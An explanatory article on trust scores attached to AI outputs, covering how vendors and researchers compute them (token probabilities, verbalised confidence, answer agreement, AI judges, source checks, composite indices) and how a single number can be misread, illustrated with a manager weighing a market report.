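# Trust scores on AI outputs: what a single reliability number measures, how decision-makers misread it, and how it could be made honest

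## What is a trust score on an AI output?

A trust score is a single number or label that a software product attaches to one piece of AI output, such as an answer, a report or a figure copied from an invoice, to indicate how far a reader can rely on it. Makers sell these scores under names including confidence score, trustworthiness score and support score. People want them largely because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently whether or not what they write is true.

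Suppose a manager at a company that makes electric cargo bikes is deciding whether to open a sales office in Poland. An AI system has written her a market report containing 20 factual claims, such as the size of the market, last year's growth, competitors' prices, and the date a subsidy ends. The report has "Trust score 95" printed at the top.

The manager wants to know whether she can act on the report without checking it. Checking all 20 claims would take a day or two, and she has to decide by Friday. The number seems to answer her question because it looks like an exam mark or a percentage, is near the top of what she assumes is a scale to 100, and covers the whole report, so she doesn't have to consider each claim separately. For *When Should I Trust This*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who use AI tools. One described a similar use for a confidence figure,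 saying it could help determine "how much research I should put in myself".

Companies that make trust scores encourage people to accept high-scoring outputs. Box, which stores and processes business documents, gives developers the advice "Accept the response" for any score of 0.90 or more in its guide *Confidence level*. Cleanlab, which sells a scoring service for language models, suggests using an output directly if its score is high. Further down the same guide, Box also warns that even a very high score is no guarantee, and tells developers to validate critical data whatever the score. A manager who sees only "Trust score 95" doesn't see that warning.

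### Why the text gives few clues to its errors

If she ignored the number, she would have trouble judging the report by reading it closely, because of how language models write.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. It writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It scores each possible next token based on the user's question and the text so far, adds one that scores well, and repeats. It produces the report's figure for the size of the Polish market the same way it produces every other word. Many products now search for relevant documents and give them to the model first, which helps, but the model still writes token by token. According to *Making GenAI reliable* (2024), from the health-data company IQVIA, it is hard to obtain a single meaningful confidence figure for a whole response because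 each token depends on the ones before it.

A language model writes false statements in the same well-formed prose as true ones. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, and Do and Geyer (2025) note in *Hide or Highlight* that models can present them with the same confidence as correct information. Cleanlab gives two examples of answers whose wording doesn't show which one needs checking. Asked which constitutional amendment a police officer would violate by putting a GPS tracker on a car without a warrant, a model correctly answers "The Fourth Amendment". Asked for the sum of 57,834,849 and 38,833,747, it answers 96,668,696, which is 100 too high.

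Signs of good sourcing are a limited guide to whether an output is reliable. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied about 369,000 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. The exchanges came from two collections of real conversations recorded up to October 2025. The chatbot invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of the exchanges, and wrote out a web address in 1.33%. The saved transcripts may lack some links that users saw on screen, so the true gap was perhaps smaller, but a phrase such as "according to industry analysts" is easy to produce. Biswas and Lin also cite *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting court opinions that an AI system had made up.

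Tone also hides differences between kinds of statement. The University of Virginia's librarian, writing in the Kansas Press Association's *How to know if you can trust an artificial intelligence chatbot’s answer* (2026), sorts AI answers into factual, interpretive, constructive and strategic ones, and observes that all four come in much the same authoritative form. The report may say in one sentence that the market grew by 12% last year and is "ready for a premium brand". The manager can look up the growth figure, but the second claim is an interpretation that no source will settle in the same way.

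### The forms a score takes

A trust score is meant to show how reliable an AI output is when the text itself doesn't. Some products prompt the model to rate its own confidence (verbalised confidence). Others have a language model grade the answer (an AI judge) or compare several answers to the same question. Products present the score to readers in a few different forms.

The simplest trust score is a number between 0 and 1. Box's software extracts fields such as title or invoice total from a document and gives each one a score. In the company's own example, the title "Albert Einstein" gets 0.875 and the document type "Resume" gets 0.5. Box explains elsewhere that 0.875 means the software is "87.5% confident". These are claim-level scores, one for each statement or field, whereas the 95 on the manager's report is a document-level score, which covers the whole output.

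Labels are coarser than numbers. Box's document viewer, for example, can show just "high" or "low" beside an extracted value. ServiceNow, a business-software company, colours its percentages green, yellow and red (*Confidence scores*, 2024). A product can also express the score in the wording of its answer. One chatbot design that Warren and colleagues showed their interviewees wrote "I can't confirm this information" where another version displayed 30%.

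A score becomes a label only after somebody decides where each band of scores begins. The most important boundary is the cut-off, above which a user accepts an output without further checking. Makers set these boundaries in different places, as the bands from Box, ServiceNow and Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM* show.

| Score | Box | ServiceNow | Cleanlab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | High: accept | High (green) | High |
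| 0.80 | Medium: verify | High (green) | Depends on the use |
| 0.60 | Low: review | Medium (yellow) | Low |

One product marks a score of 0.80 green, while another treats it as a reason to check the output. Box treats its score bands as suggestions, and notes that 0.70 may be good enough for tagging files in a content library but not for extracting financial data from an invoice.

A groundedness rating measures whether a text agrees with source documents that the user or the product supplies, which is narrower than whether the text is correct. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a "support score" from 0 to 1 that loosely approximates the share of claims backed by those documents, counting each sentence as one claim. In Google's example about the film *Titanic*, two sentences, one naming James Cameron as director and one giving 1997 as the release year, score 0.99 together.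 If the second sentence instead names Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as the stars, the score drops to 0.54. Winslet did star in the film, but a sentence that is only partly right counts as unsupported.

An answer that agrees with its source can still be wrong if the source is wrong or out of date. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a tool that flags claims the source doesn't support and can correct them. In one example, an answer gives an interest rate of 5%, the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the tool changes the answer to 4.5%. If the rate has changed since then, the corrected answer is fully grounded but wrong, so Microsoft advises users to keep their sources accurate and up to date. A grounded answer can also fail to address the question, which is why Amazon's cloud division, AWS, scores relevance separately. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check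 to filter hallucinations in responses* gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of Japan and is told that the capital of the UK is London, which is correct and fully supported by the source but irrelevant.

The last common form is the composite index, which merges several qualities into one number. TrustifAI, a small open-source tool, computes a "Trust Score" for an answer from four components. The default weights are 0.40 for support from the retrieved documents, 0.30 for closeness in meaning to those documents, 0.20 for consistency across repeated answers and 0.10 for diversity of sources. The tool then labels the answer "reliable", "acceptable" or "unreliable". With these weights, an answer that scores only 0.5 for support and full marks for everything else totals 0.80. Future AGI, another vendor of composite scores, warns in *Trust score* that a total of 0.85 can hide a component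 at 0.3.

A reader can't tell from the name "trust score" which of these a number is. Fiddler's *Trust score* uses the term for separate ratings of safety, faithfulness, relevance and other qualities, while TrustifAI uses it for a weighted sum. The manager's 95 could be a probability, a share of supported sentences or a blend.

### Scores for systems

The number could also describe the software that wrote the report rather than this particular report. A benchmark result, for example, is a model's average performance on a fixed set of test tasks. If the model behind the market report had answered 95% of a test's questions correctly, every report it wrote would get the same 95, whether sound or faulty. A score can help people decide which reports to check only if it varies from report to report.

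Many published scores rate whole systems. Princeton's *Methodology* defines an overall reliability score for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, as the mean of their scores for consistency, predictability and robustness across an evaluation. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, rates models on six dimensions, including transparency and reputation, and condenses the result into a number from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. In *The Credit Score for AI*, Safe Security gives each AI agent an "AI Trust Score" out of 100 and likens it to a credit score.

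Collibra's *AI trust score* describes a score that is even further from the manager's question, because it rates how well an organisation governs its AI. A project gains points when it has a named owner, a written description and a link to the models it uses. A project whose risk assessment comes out "high" earns 10 points out of 100 on that factor, while one without any assessment earns none, because the score gives credit for doing the assessment. This is useful to a compliance department, but a well-governed project can still produce a report with the wrong subsidy date in it.

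### Terms for the score and for its reader

Suppose the manager's company has kept 100 earlier reports from the same system, and her staff have checked every claim in them. They found that 70 reports were entirely correct and the other 30 each contained at least one error.

Nobody can judge the scores on those reports until someone defines the target event, which is the event whose probability a score is meant to give. Here the target event is "every claim in this report is correct". The base rate is the share of all outputs, regardless of score, for which this is true, in this case 70%.

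Trust scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the reports scored 0.8 are free of error. Some makers promise calibrated scores. According to Vectara's *HHEM v2*, a score of 0.8 from the company's model means an 80% chance that a text is factually consistent with its input. The score does not measure whether the input itself is true.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones, regardless of the score's absolute values. A product that gave 0.52 to each of the 70 sound reports and 0.51 to each of the 30 faulty ones would discriminate perfectly, though its numbers would be poor estimates of the probability that a report is sound. If it instead gave all 100 reports 0.70, it would be perfectly calibrated on them but useless for choosing which to check.

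Both measures also apply to human judgement. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants rate how likely it is that an AI partner picked the right piece, and the analysis reports their calibration and discrimination separately. Participants also rate how confident the partner sounds, since a person can think a reply sounds confident without believing it.

Trust is an attitude of the person who reads the score. Do and Geyer use a definition from the human-factors researchers Lee and See, who describe trust as the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The manager trusts the system if she expects its report to help her with a decision that could cost her company money. Trustworthiness is a quality of the system or the output. A report whose 20 claims are all correct deserves her trust whether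 or not she gives it. A product's "trustworthiness score" only estimates this quality. Cleanlab acknowledges that its score may be low for a correct answer if the model would probably get similar questions wrong.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an output. The manager relies on the report when she signs the lease, even if she has misgivings but must sign by Friday. Biswas and Lin repeat a warning from earlier reviews against treating observed dependence on a system as a sign that the system is trustworthy. If a thousand managers sign leases based on such reports, we know that people use the product, but not whether the reports are right.

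Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, as when the manager budgets for a subsidy that ended last spring because the report gave a later date. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. For example, she distrusts an accurate market figure and pays a consultant to work it out again, then gets the same number two weeks after the decision was due.

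## How is the score computed?

A score such as the manager's 95 usually comes from one of five signals or a mixture of them. A scoring program can read the probabilities the model assigned to the words it chose, ask the model how sure it is, or ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. It can also have a language model grade the answer, or compare the answer with source documents. A program can obtain each signal in seconds, and each tends to correlate, more or less strongly, with the answer being right, but none is a direct observation of whether the Polish market grew by 12%.

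### Token probabilities

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token as it writes, so these probabilities are already available when the answer is finished. The scoring program takes the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote and combines them, usually by averaging their logarithms. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low just because they contain more tokens. If the model wrote three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, their product is about 0.41, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 0.74.

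That 0.74 describes the wording, so a model that has learned the growth rate well may still split its probability between "grew by 12%", "rose 12%" and "expanded by 12%". As *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) explains, a model spreads probability over a vocabulary, which is different from giving the probability that a statement is valid. A program could also compute the score from only the token "12" or from the whole sentence. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of maths questions, found that the choice of tokens and the way of combining them both affect the quality of the score.

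Training a raw model to be an assistant can also make its scores less informative. In the multiple-choice tests of *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one option, so their scores hardly varied from question to question. The relationship between probability and correctness can even reverse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested Qwen3, which lets users switch step-by-step reasoning on or off. In the same 8-billion-parameter model, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

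Some providers don't release these probabilities. When Goh and Mueller (2026) ran their tests for *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, they could not obtain the probabilities for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

### Verbalised confidence

Any model can answer the question "How confident are you, from 0 to 100?", and asking takes one short request. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced the internal activity of three open models and found that the models form a confidence estimate while answering, store it just after the answer, and retrieve it when asked. The stored estimate explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

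Even so, the number depends heavily on how the question is asked. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence figures from different prompt formats. Two of the formats, one of them a plain 0 to 100, correlated at just 0.126, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers had set 0.60 as the minimum for a stable quantity. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been unsure. The model expressed certainty in 14% of them when it replied in words, and in 80% when it had to pick a number.

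Verbalised confidence is also coarse. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, asked nine models yes-or-no questions from three datasets and counted the distinct confidence levels in their answers. Each pairing of model and dataset produced between 1 and 13 levels. GPT-4o-mini used two levels on one dataset, and GPT-5-nano gave the same confidence throughout. Suppose the manager wants her staff to check the least certain 30% of claims, but the model has given half of all the claims 0.90 and the other half 0.95. No cut-off will select 30%. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help, because it changes the two values without adding any new levels.

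The same numbers ranked cases surprisingly well, so a score can be coarse and still rank well. Sun and colleagues got up to 282 levels by asking ten narrower questions about each case and combining the replies with a formula fitted to labelled examples. This took ten times as many requests.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. If a model has no firm basis for an answer, its answers should vary, so a program can treat agreement between runs as a sign of correctness. If eight runs out of ten give the growth rate as 12%, the agreement is 0.8.

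Counting works for numbers, but sentences can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, deals with this by sorting answers into groups by meaning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sets out the procedure. The program generates five answers. A smaller language model then tests whether one answer implies another and the other implies it back, and if both hold, the two go into the same group. Finally the program computes

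SE = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Say that five answers about the Polish subsidy include three that mean "it ends on 30 June" and two that mean "it ends on 31 December". With natural logarithms the entropy is 0.67. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if all five differed. A product can turn low entropy into a high trust score.

The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) separates arbitrary errors, which vary from run to run, from consistent ones, which comparing answers cannot expose. If the model learned the wrong subsidy date from a widely copied trade article, all five answers might repeat it. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* measured an average entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, a small difference compared with the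 spread within each group. Models also repeat mistakes when writing code. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), four models each attempted 50 coding tasks repeatedly, and GPT-5 reliably failed in the same way on 19 of them and Llama 4 on 33.

Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, the collision index is

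C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / n(n − 1)

which is the probability that two wrong answers picked at random are identical. For six wrong answers, four of one kind and two of another, it is 14/30, or 0.47. The index was higher with Qwen3's reasoning mode on in all ten comparisons, covering five sets of problems and two sizes of model. On one set of 500 maths problems the smaller model went from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the model wrong less often. When it did go wrong, though, asking again was less likely to reveal it.

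### AI judges

An AI judge receives the question, the answer and grading instructions, and returns a mark whose meaning depends on those instructions. Under one widely used prompt, which Goh and Mueller adapted for comparison with their own method, the judge considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The depth of a market report could therefore offset the marks it lost for getting a subsidy date wrong.

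A judge that looks only at correctness still needs a source of knowledge. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites earlier research which found that judges without a reference answer agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could have answered correctly themselves. This is discouraging for the manager, who most needs help with claims about Poland that language models are likely to get wrong.

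Longer extractions are also harder to score. Goh and Mueller found that a judge grading a whole extraction at once tends to overlook errors in some fields. Asking for a separate mark on every field in a single request makes the judge check each one, but it divides its effort badly. Using one request per field works better but costs more. A finance company that did this for documents with over 50 fields hit its provider's usage limits.

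### Checks against sources

The groundedness ratings in Google's and Microsoft's products compare sentences with a supplied text. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter check to long Chinese legal research reports. It gives each cited law or case three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the particular claim it is cited for. The program multiplies the three scores, so a citation that fails completely on any of them scores zero. The report's trust score is the average over all its citations.

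The manager's report might cite a real ministry web page and summarise its subsidy rules correctly, but then use them to predict sales to delivery firms when the rules cover only households. The third score would then be 0.

*LegalCiteTrust* gives a report that cites no laws or cases a perfect trust score of 1.0 and relies on a separate component to register the missing evidence. Cleanlab, whose product competes with groundedness scores, objects that these scores detect only conflicts between the answer and the retrieved text, and can miss faulty reasoning or insufficient retrieved text.

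### Mixing agreement with self-assessment

Since the signals fail in different ways, many products combine them. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, proposed a simple mixture called BSDetector, for "bad and speculative answers":

C = βO + (1 − β)S

C is the confidence score, O is the observed consistency of repeated answers, S is the model's assessment of its own answer, and β is a weight fixed at 0.7.

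To get O, the program asks the model for five more answers, with the randomness turned up and an instruction to reason step by step. It scores each new answer's similarity to the original as 0.8s + 0.2r, where s comes from a small model that judges whether the two answers contradict each other, and r is 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. O is the average of the five similarities. To get S, the program asks the model two follow-up questions about whether its original answer was right. "Correct" counts as 1, "incorrect" as 0 and "I am not sure" as 0.5. Chen and Mueller used these options because asking for a number from 0 to 100 tended to produce scores above 90.

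Suppose four of the five new answers repeat the 12% growth figure and one contradicts it, so O is 0.8. The model then replies "correct" to one follow-up question and "I am not sure" to the other, which makes S 0.75. The score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.79.

Chen and Mueller included self-assessment partly to catch nonsense that a model repeats consistently, but they gave it too little weight to do much. If all five new answers are identical to the original and the small model finds no contradiction, O is 1, and C cannot fall below 0.7 even if the model calls its own answer incorrect both times. They also recommend a larger β the more one trusts the model's self-assessment. In the formula, a larger β gives self-assessment less weight, so following this advice would have the opposite of the intended effect.

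Cleanlab built its commercial scoring service on this research. By default, the service generates eight extra answers instead of five, and customers can choose whether to compare answers by meaning, by shared words or in other ways. Scores can vary between runs because they depend on new model output. Score ranges also differ slightly between quality settings, so Cleanlab tells customers in *Advanced Usage* to settle on a setting before choosing a cut-off.

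In an example from the same guide, a model gives a number when asked for the ISBN of R. F. Kuang's novel *Katabasis*, and the service scores the answer 0.41. According to the accompanying written explanation, Kuang may not have written such a book (she did), and the score should be close to zero. A reader who saw only the 0.41 would think the answer was doubtful, while the explanation implies that it is plainly wrong.

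### Scoring an extraction field by field

Goh and Mueller's method, CONSTRUCT (March 2026), scores structured outputs, in which a model fills in named fields such as "vendor" or "total amount" from a document. It gives each field a claim-level score and the whole output a document-level score. They have a commercial interest in the method, since they wrote the paper at Cleanlab, which has sold trust scoring by the token. They report that finance and insurance companies use it. In January, Northcutt (2026) announced in *Letter from the CEO* that Cleanlab had been bought by Handshake, a careers network that also supplies data for training AI.

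CONSTRUCT sends five requests at the same time to a verifying model, which can be the model that did the extraction or another one. Each request contains the original instructions and document, the list of required fields, and the extracted values. In request 1 the model scores the whole document, in requests 2 and 3 it scores each field, and in requests 4 and 5 it does some of both.

| Call | What the verifier does | Score for the document | Score for each field |
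|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argues that the output is wrong, then rates it | 0–100 | None |
| 2 | Rates every field with a number | None directly | 0–100 |
| 3 | Rates every field in words | None directly | Five steps from "Certain" (1) to "Likely Incorrect" (0) |
| 4 | Lists inaccurate fields, then rates the output | 0–100 | 0.1 if listed, 0.9 if not |
| 5 | Weighs the evidence for each field, lists weak ones, then rates the output | 0–10 | 0.1 if listed, 0.9 if not |

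The program converts all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A field's final score is the plain average of its results from calls 2 to 5. For the document score, the program takes the harmonic mean of the field scores from call 2 and does the same for call 3. The harmonic mean is the number of fields divided by the sum of 1/score. The program then averages those two figures with the three direct document ratings from calls 1, 4 and 5.

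The designers chose several of these numbers. Goh and Mueller set 0.1 and 0.9 by hand because they found the verifier's token probabilities too overconfident and noisy to use. The prompt for call 2 forbids a score above 50 for any value the verifier cannot check, so a 50 may reflect that instruction more than an estimate of the odds. The verifier also works from the same document as the first model, so it can miss errors in the document, as groundedness ratings can.

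### From field scores to one number

The paper's introductory example shows how much the published score depends on the last step. A model reads a note about a payment of $1,530.00 to Brightstone Manufacturing for an invoice dated 12 February 2024. It gets the vendor and currency right, but gives the date as 31 February and the amount as $1,530.50. The field scores are 0.99 for the vendor, 0.03 for the date, 0.16 for the amount and 0.98 for the currency, and the published score for the document is 0.18.

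Other rules would turn the same four field scores into very different totals. The last column of the table shows the total each of those rules would give a report like the manager's if 19 of its claims scored 0.95 and one scored 0.05.

| Rule | Invoice | Report with 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Goh and Mueller chose the harmonic mean because they count an output as wrong if any field is wrong, and a single low score lowers the harmonic mean sharply. With the arithmetic mean, an invoice with an impossible date and a wrong amount lands in the middle of the scale, and a report with one almost certainly false claim reaches 0.91. But a single low score lowers the harmonic mean less in a longer output. If one item scores 0.05 and the rest score 0.95, the harmonic mean is 0.17 for an output with four fields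 and 0.50 for one with 20 claims.

The published 0.18 differs from 0.10 because CONSTRUCT applies the harmonic mean to calls 2 and 3 separately, then averages those two results with the direct ratings. That final average can offset much of the harmonic mean's penalty for a low-scoring field. If calls 2 and 3 both rated a field as almost certainly wrong, their harmonic means would be close to 0. If the other three calls missed the error and rated the document 0.9, the final score would still be about 0.54.

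The invoice's field scores may be only illustrative. When all five calls return, the fixed values of 0.1 and 0.9 keep every field score between 0.05 and 0.95, and the paper's later worked examples stay within those limits. Its scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.03 for the invoice could arise only if some calls had timed out, because the program ignores calls that time out.

### Composite indices

The scores described so far combine several estimates of whether an output is correct. Composite indices instead combine different qualities, usually by a weighted sum. The designer chooses a weight for each quality so that the weights add up to 1, multiplies each quality's score by its weight and adds the results. A high score on one quality then offsets a low score on another, as in TrustifAI's score, and the weights determine by how much.

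*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores the recorded steps of an AI agent with a weighted sum of ten components. These include whether the user's instructions reached the model unaltered, whether the agent's tools returned correct data, and how well the agent resisted attacks. Security has a weight of 0.08, so an agent that scored 0 for security and 100 for everything else would total 92.

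To prevent this, AgentAudit caps the total at 30 if security, faithfulness to the tools' output or execution integrity (how closely the agent kept to the expected steps) scores 29.9 or less, so the 92 becomes 30. But this makes the total jump at the threshold. With perfect marks elsewhere, an agent that scores 29.9 for security gets a total of 30, while one that scores 30 gets 94.4. The cap also doesn't cover the two components with the highest weights, unaltered instructions and correct tool data. Nag and colleagues give each a weight of 0.15 because a failure in either invalidates every later stage, yet an agent with 0 for correct tool data and 100 for everything else would still total 85.

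Multiplication avoids the cliff. Li and colleagues score a legal report as

final score = (coverage + support) × trust

Coverage is how fully the report addresses the required issues, support is how much legal evidence it supplies, and trust is the average citation score described earlier. All three run from 0 to 1, so the final score runs from 0 to 2. Halving trust halves the final score, and if trust is 0, the final score is 0 however thorough the report is.

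Even when the component scores are multiplied, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. Li and colleagues gave a model that could already search statutes a tool for finding court cases. Its reports then contained more evidence, which raised support from 0.34 to 0.49, but their citations were less reliable, which lowered trust from 0.80 to 0.74. The final score still rose from 0.97 to 1.03.

A larger problem is that a report without citations gets a perfect trust score, so it can outscore reports that cite sources. GPT-5's reports averaged 0.95 for coverage. If they had kept that coverage but cited nothing, support would have dropped to about 0 and trust would have risen to 1, for a total of about 0.95. Three of the seven systems tested scored less than that with their citations included.

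### Who sets the weights

In most of these scores, the designers chose the weights themselves. Nag and colleagues give reasons for their weights but describe them as defaults that still need calibrating against evidence. Li and colleagues count coverage and support equally, which is also a judgement because it assumes that a point of coverage is worth as much as a point of legal evidence.

Research on software security offers a more principled approach. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (Yarotskyi, Pereira and Campos, 2026) uses a method called Logic Score of Preference. The designer has to specify which criteria an application must meet together and where strength in one can make up for weakness in another, a choice that is left implicit in a plain weighted sum. The score builds on a framework by Lemes and colleagues that bases its weights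 on records of real vulnerabilities, so a coding practice counts for more if neglecting it has often led to security holes.

Such weights are based on how often each flaw occurs, but a rare flaw can do more damage than a common one. They also apply only to the kind of software that produced the records. For market reports, the equivalent would be a record of past errors and the damage they did. The manager's company could check which errors in the 30 faulty reports in its archive led to a bad decision. A wrong subsidy date might deserve far more weight than a competitor's price that was a few euros off.

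## What exactly does the number claim?

The manager can't use the 95 on her report until she knows its target event, however well the designer chose the signals and weights. On a report with 20 claims, "Trust score 95" could mean at least five different things.

| What the 95 could describe | What it would mean for her report | Chance that all 20 claims are right |
|---|---|---|
| The share of claims that are right | 19 are right and one is wrong | Zero |
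| The chance that every claim is right | The report is probably free of error | 95% |
| The record of similar reports | 95 of 100 comparable reports were free of error | About 95%, if the comparison is fair |
| Agreement with sources | The cited documents support 19 of the 20 claims | Depends on the sources |
| A rank | The report scored higher than 95% of other reports | Depends on the other reports |

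If the 95 is an exact share of claims, the report must contain an error. In practice a program can only estimate the share, so the number would mean one error per 20 claims on average, and this report might have none or three. The share also depends on how the program divides the text into claims. "The market grew by 12% to €400 million" could count as one claim or two. If the program split the 20 claims into 40 smaller ones and only one was wrong, the share would rise from 95% to 97.5% without any change to the report.

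A track record depends on which past reports count as similar. In the company's archive of 100 checked reports, 70 were entirely correct. Suppose 60 of the 100 were about Germany, and 57 of those were correct (95%). The other 40 were about smaller markets, and only 13 were correct (about 33%). The vendor could truthfully print 95 based on the German reports, even though the manager is asking about Poland.

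A report's rank depends on the quality of the other reports in its batch. If only two reports in a batch of 100 were free of error, at least three of the top five would contain errors, even if the score ranked the whole batch perfectly.

### From one claim to a whole report

People can easily mistake a 95% chance that each claim is right for a 95% chance that the report is right. If errors are independent, meaning that an error in one claim makes an error in another no more or less likely, the chance that all n claims are right is

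P = pⁿ

where p is the chance that any one claim is right. For 20 claims at 95% each, P is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For 40 claims it is about 13%. So if the manager's 95 applies to each claim, her report is more likely than not to contain an error, and a report twice as long would very probably contain one.

Raising the accuracy of each claim to 99% would give the 20-claim report an 82% chance of having no errors. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 99.74% accuracy per claim, or roughly one error in 390 claims.

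Real errors may not be independent, so the formula should be compared with measured results. Goh and Mueller, who designed the CONSTRUCT scoring method, measured how accurately five language models extracted data from documents. They calculated the share of individual fields that were right and the share of documents in which every field was right. The table shows their results for GPT-5, and its last column applies the formula to the field accuracy.

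| Task | Fields per document | Fields right | Documents fully right | Predicted if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 7 | 94.9% | 70.0% | 69% |
| Personal data | 56 | 97.9% | 46.0% | 30% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 30.0% | 35% |
| Data tables | 7 | 95.6% | 76.0% | 73% |

(Goh and Mueller give seven fields for the data tables, but their printed example has eight, which would lower the prediction to 70%.)

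GPT-5 had its highest field accuracy on personal data, yet it made at least one error in more than half of those documents. For the same batch of work, a product could report 98, the percentage of correct fields, or 46, the percentage of documents with no errors, and both numbers would be correct.

The two measures can rank models differently. On the insurance claims, GPT-4.1-mini got fewer fields right than GPT-5 (75.0% against 76.7%) but more documents fully right (33.3% against 30.0%). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both got 77.5% of fields right, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got 40% of documents fully right and Gemini 3 Pro got 30%.

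Field accuracy can also look high because many fields are easy. The personal-data task has 56 fields, such as name, bank account and eye colour, and the model has to fill in those that apply to a short text and leave the rest blank. Only four apply to the paper's sample text, a message about a course fee. A program that left every field blank would get the other 52 right, scoring 93% on that text.

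### Why errors cluster

The formula predicted the financial results almost exactly. On personal data, it predicted much worse results than GPT-5 achieved, probably because GPT-5's errors there tended to fall in the same documents.

Consider 100 reports with 20 claims each, in which 100 of the 2,000 claims are wrong. In every case below, 95% of claims are right:

- If each report contains exactly one error, no report is flawless.
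- If the errors are scattered at random, about 36 reports are flawless.
- If 20 reports contain five errors each, the other 80 are flawless.
- If five reports are wrong from beginning to end, the other 95 are flawless.

With 56 fields and 97.9% accuracy, GPT-5 averaged about 1.2 errors per personal-data document. Since 46% of the documents had no errors, the rest averaged about 2.2 each. If the errors had been independent, about 30% of the documents would have had none, and the rest would have averaged 1.7 each.

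Errors cluster when they have a common cause. In one of Goh and Mueller's examples, GPT-4.1-mini had to describe a small data table. The instructions told it to leave the highest and lowest values blank for any column of text, but it filled in both for one such column, so a single misunderstanding made two fields wrong. Similarly, an outdated trade article could make the market size, growth rate and sales forecast in a market report all wrong.

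The formula also assumes that all fields are equally hard. If two fields are each right 90% of the time, independent errors leave 81% of documents flawless. If one field is always right and the other is right 80% of the time, the average is still 90%, but only 80% of documents are flawless. Unequal difficulty therefore lowers the prediction, so independent errors would be expected to leave at most 30% of documents flawless on personal data. This strengthens the case for clustering. Unequal difficulty could also explain the insurance results, since one or two hard fields would be enough to bring the share of flawless documents below 35%.

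Clustering means the chance that the manager's report has no errors could be well above 36%, even if each claim has a 95% chance of being right. It also means that if she checks two claims and finds one wrong, she has reason to doubt the other 18.

### A ranking on a probability scale

CONSTRUCT's document score runs from 0 to 1, and Goh and Mueller write that a score near 1 indicates an output whose fields are likely all correct. That sounds like the chance that every field is right, but they explain in a footnote that their work focuses on detecting errors, whereas people associate confidence scores with calibration. This is partly why they call the result a "trustworthiness score".

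Detecting errors requires good discrimination but not calibration. If a program squared every score, 0.95 would become 0.90 and 0.64 would become 0.41, but the order would stay the same. Staff who check the lowest-scoring documents first would still check the same ones. A manager who read the scores as probabilities would think the error rate of the documents that had scored 0.95 had doubled from 5% to 10%.

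A particular score may mean little. In CONSTRUCT, for example, a field with full marks normally scores 0.95 because of values the designers set by hand, not because anyone counted how often such fields are wrong.

The document scores are no easier to interpret. In an invented insurance call, a shopkeeper reports that a customer slipped on a wet floor. GPT-4.1-mini extracts the details correctly but adds an insured object, "OBJ-000001", that the caller never mentioned. CONSTRUCT scores the output 0.64. One wrong output can't show that 0.64 is a bad probability, because about a third of outputs with that score should be wrong if the scores are calibrated. Checking this would require collecting many outputs with scores near 0.64 and counting the correct ones. Goh and Mueller's tests instead measure how well the scores rank outputs, how many real errors are among the lowest-scoring outputs, and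 how far apart the average scores of right and wrong outputs are.

They want a wide gap between the average scores of right and wrong outputs so that people can interpret the size of a score as well as its rank. But a wide gap doesn't make a score the probability that an output is right. If right outputs averaged 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, the manager still wouldn't know what share of the outputs that scored 0.7 were right.

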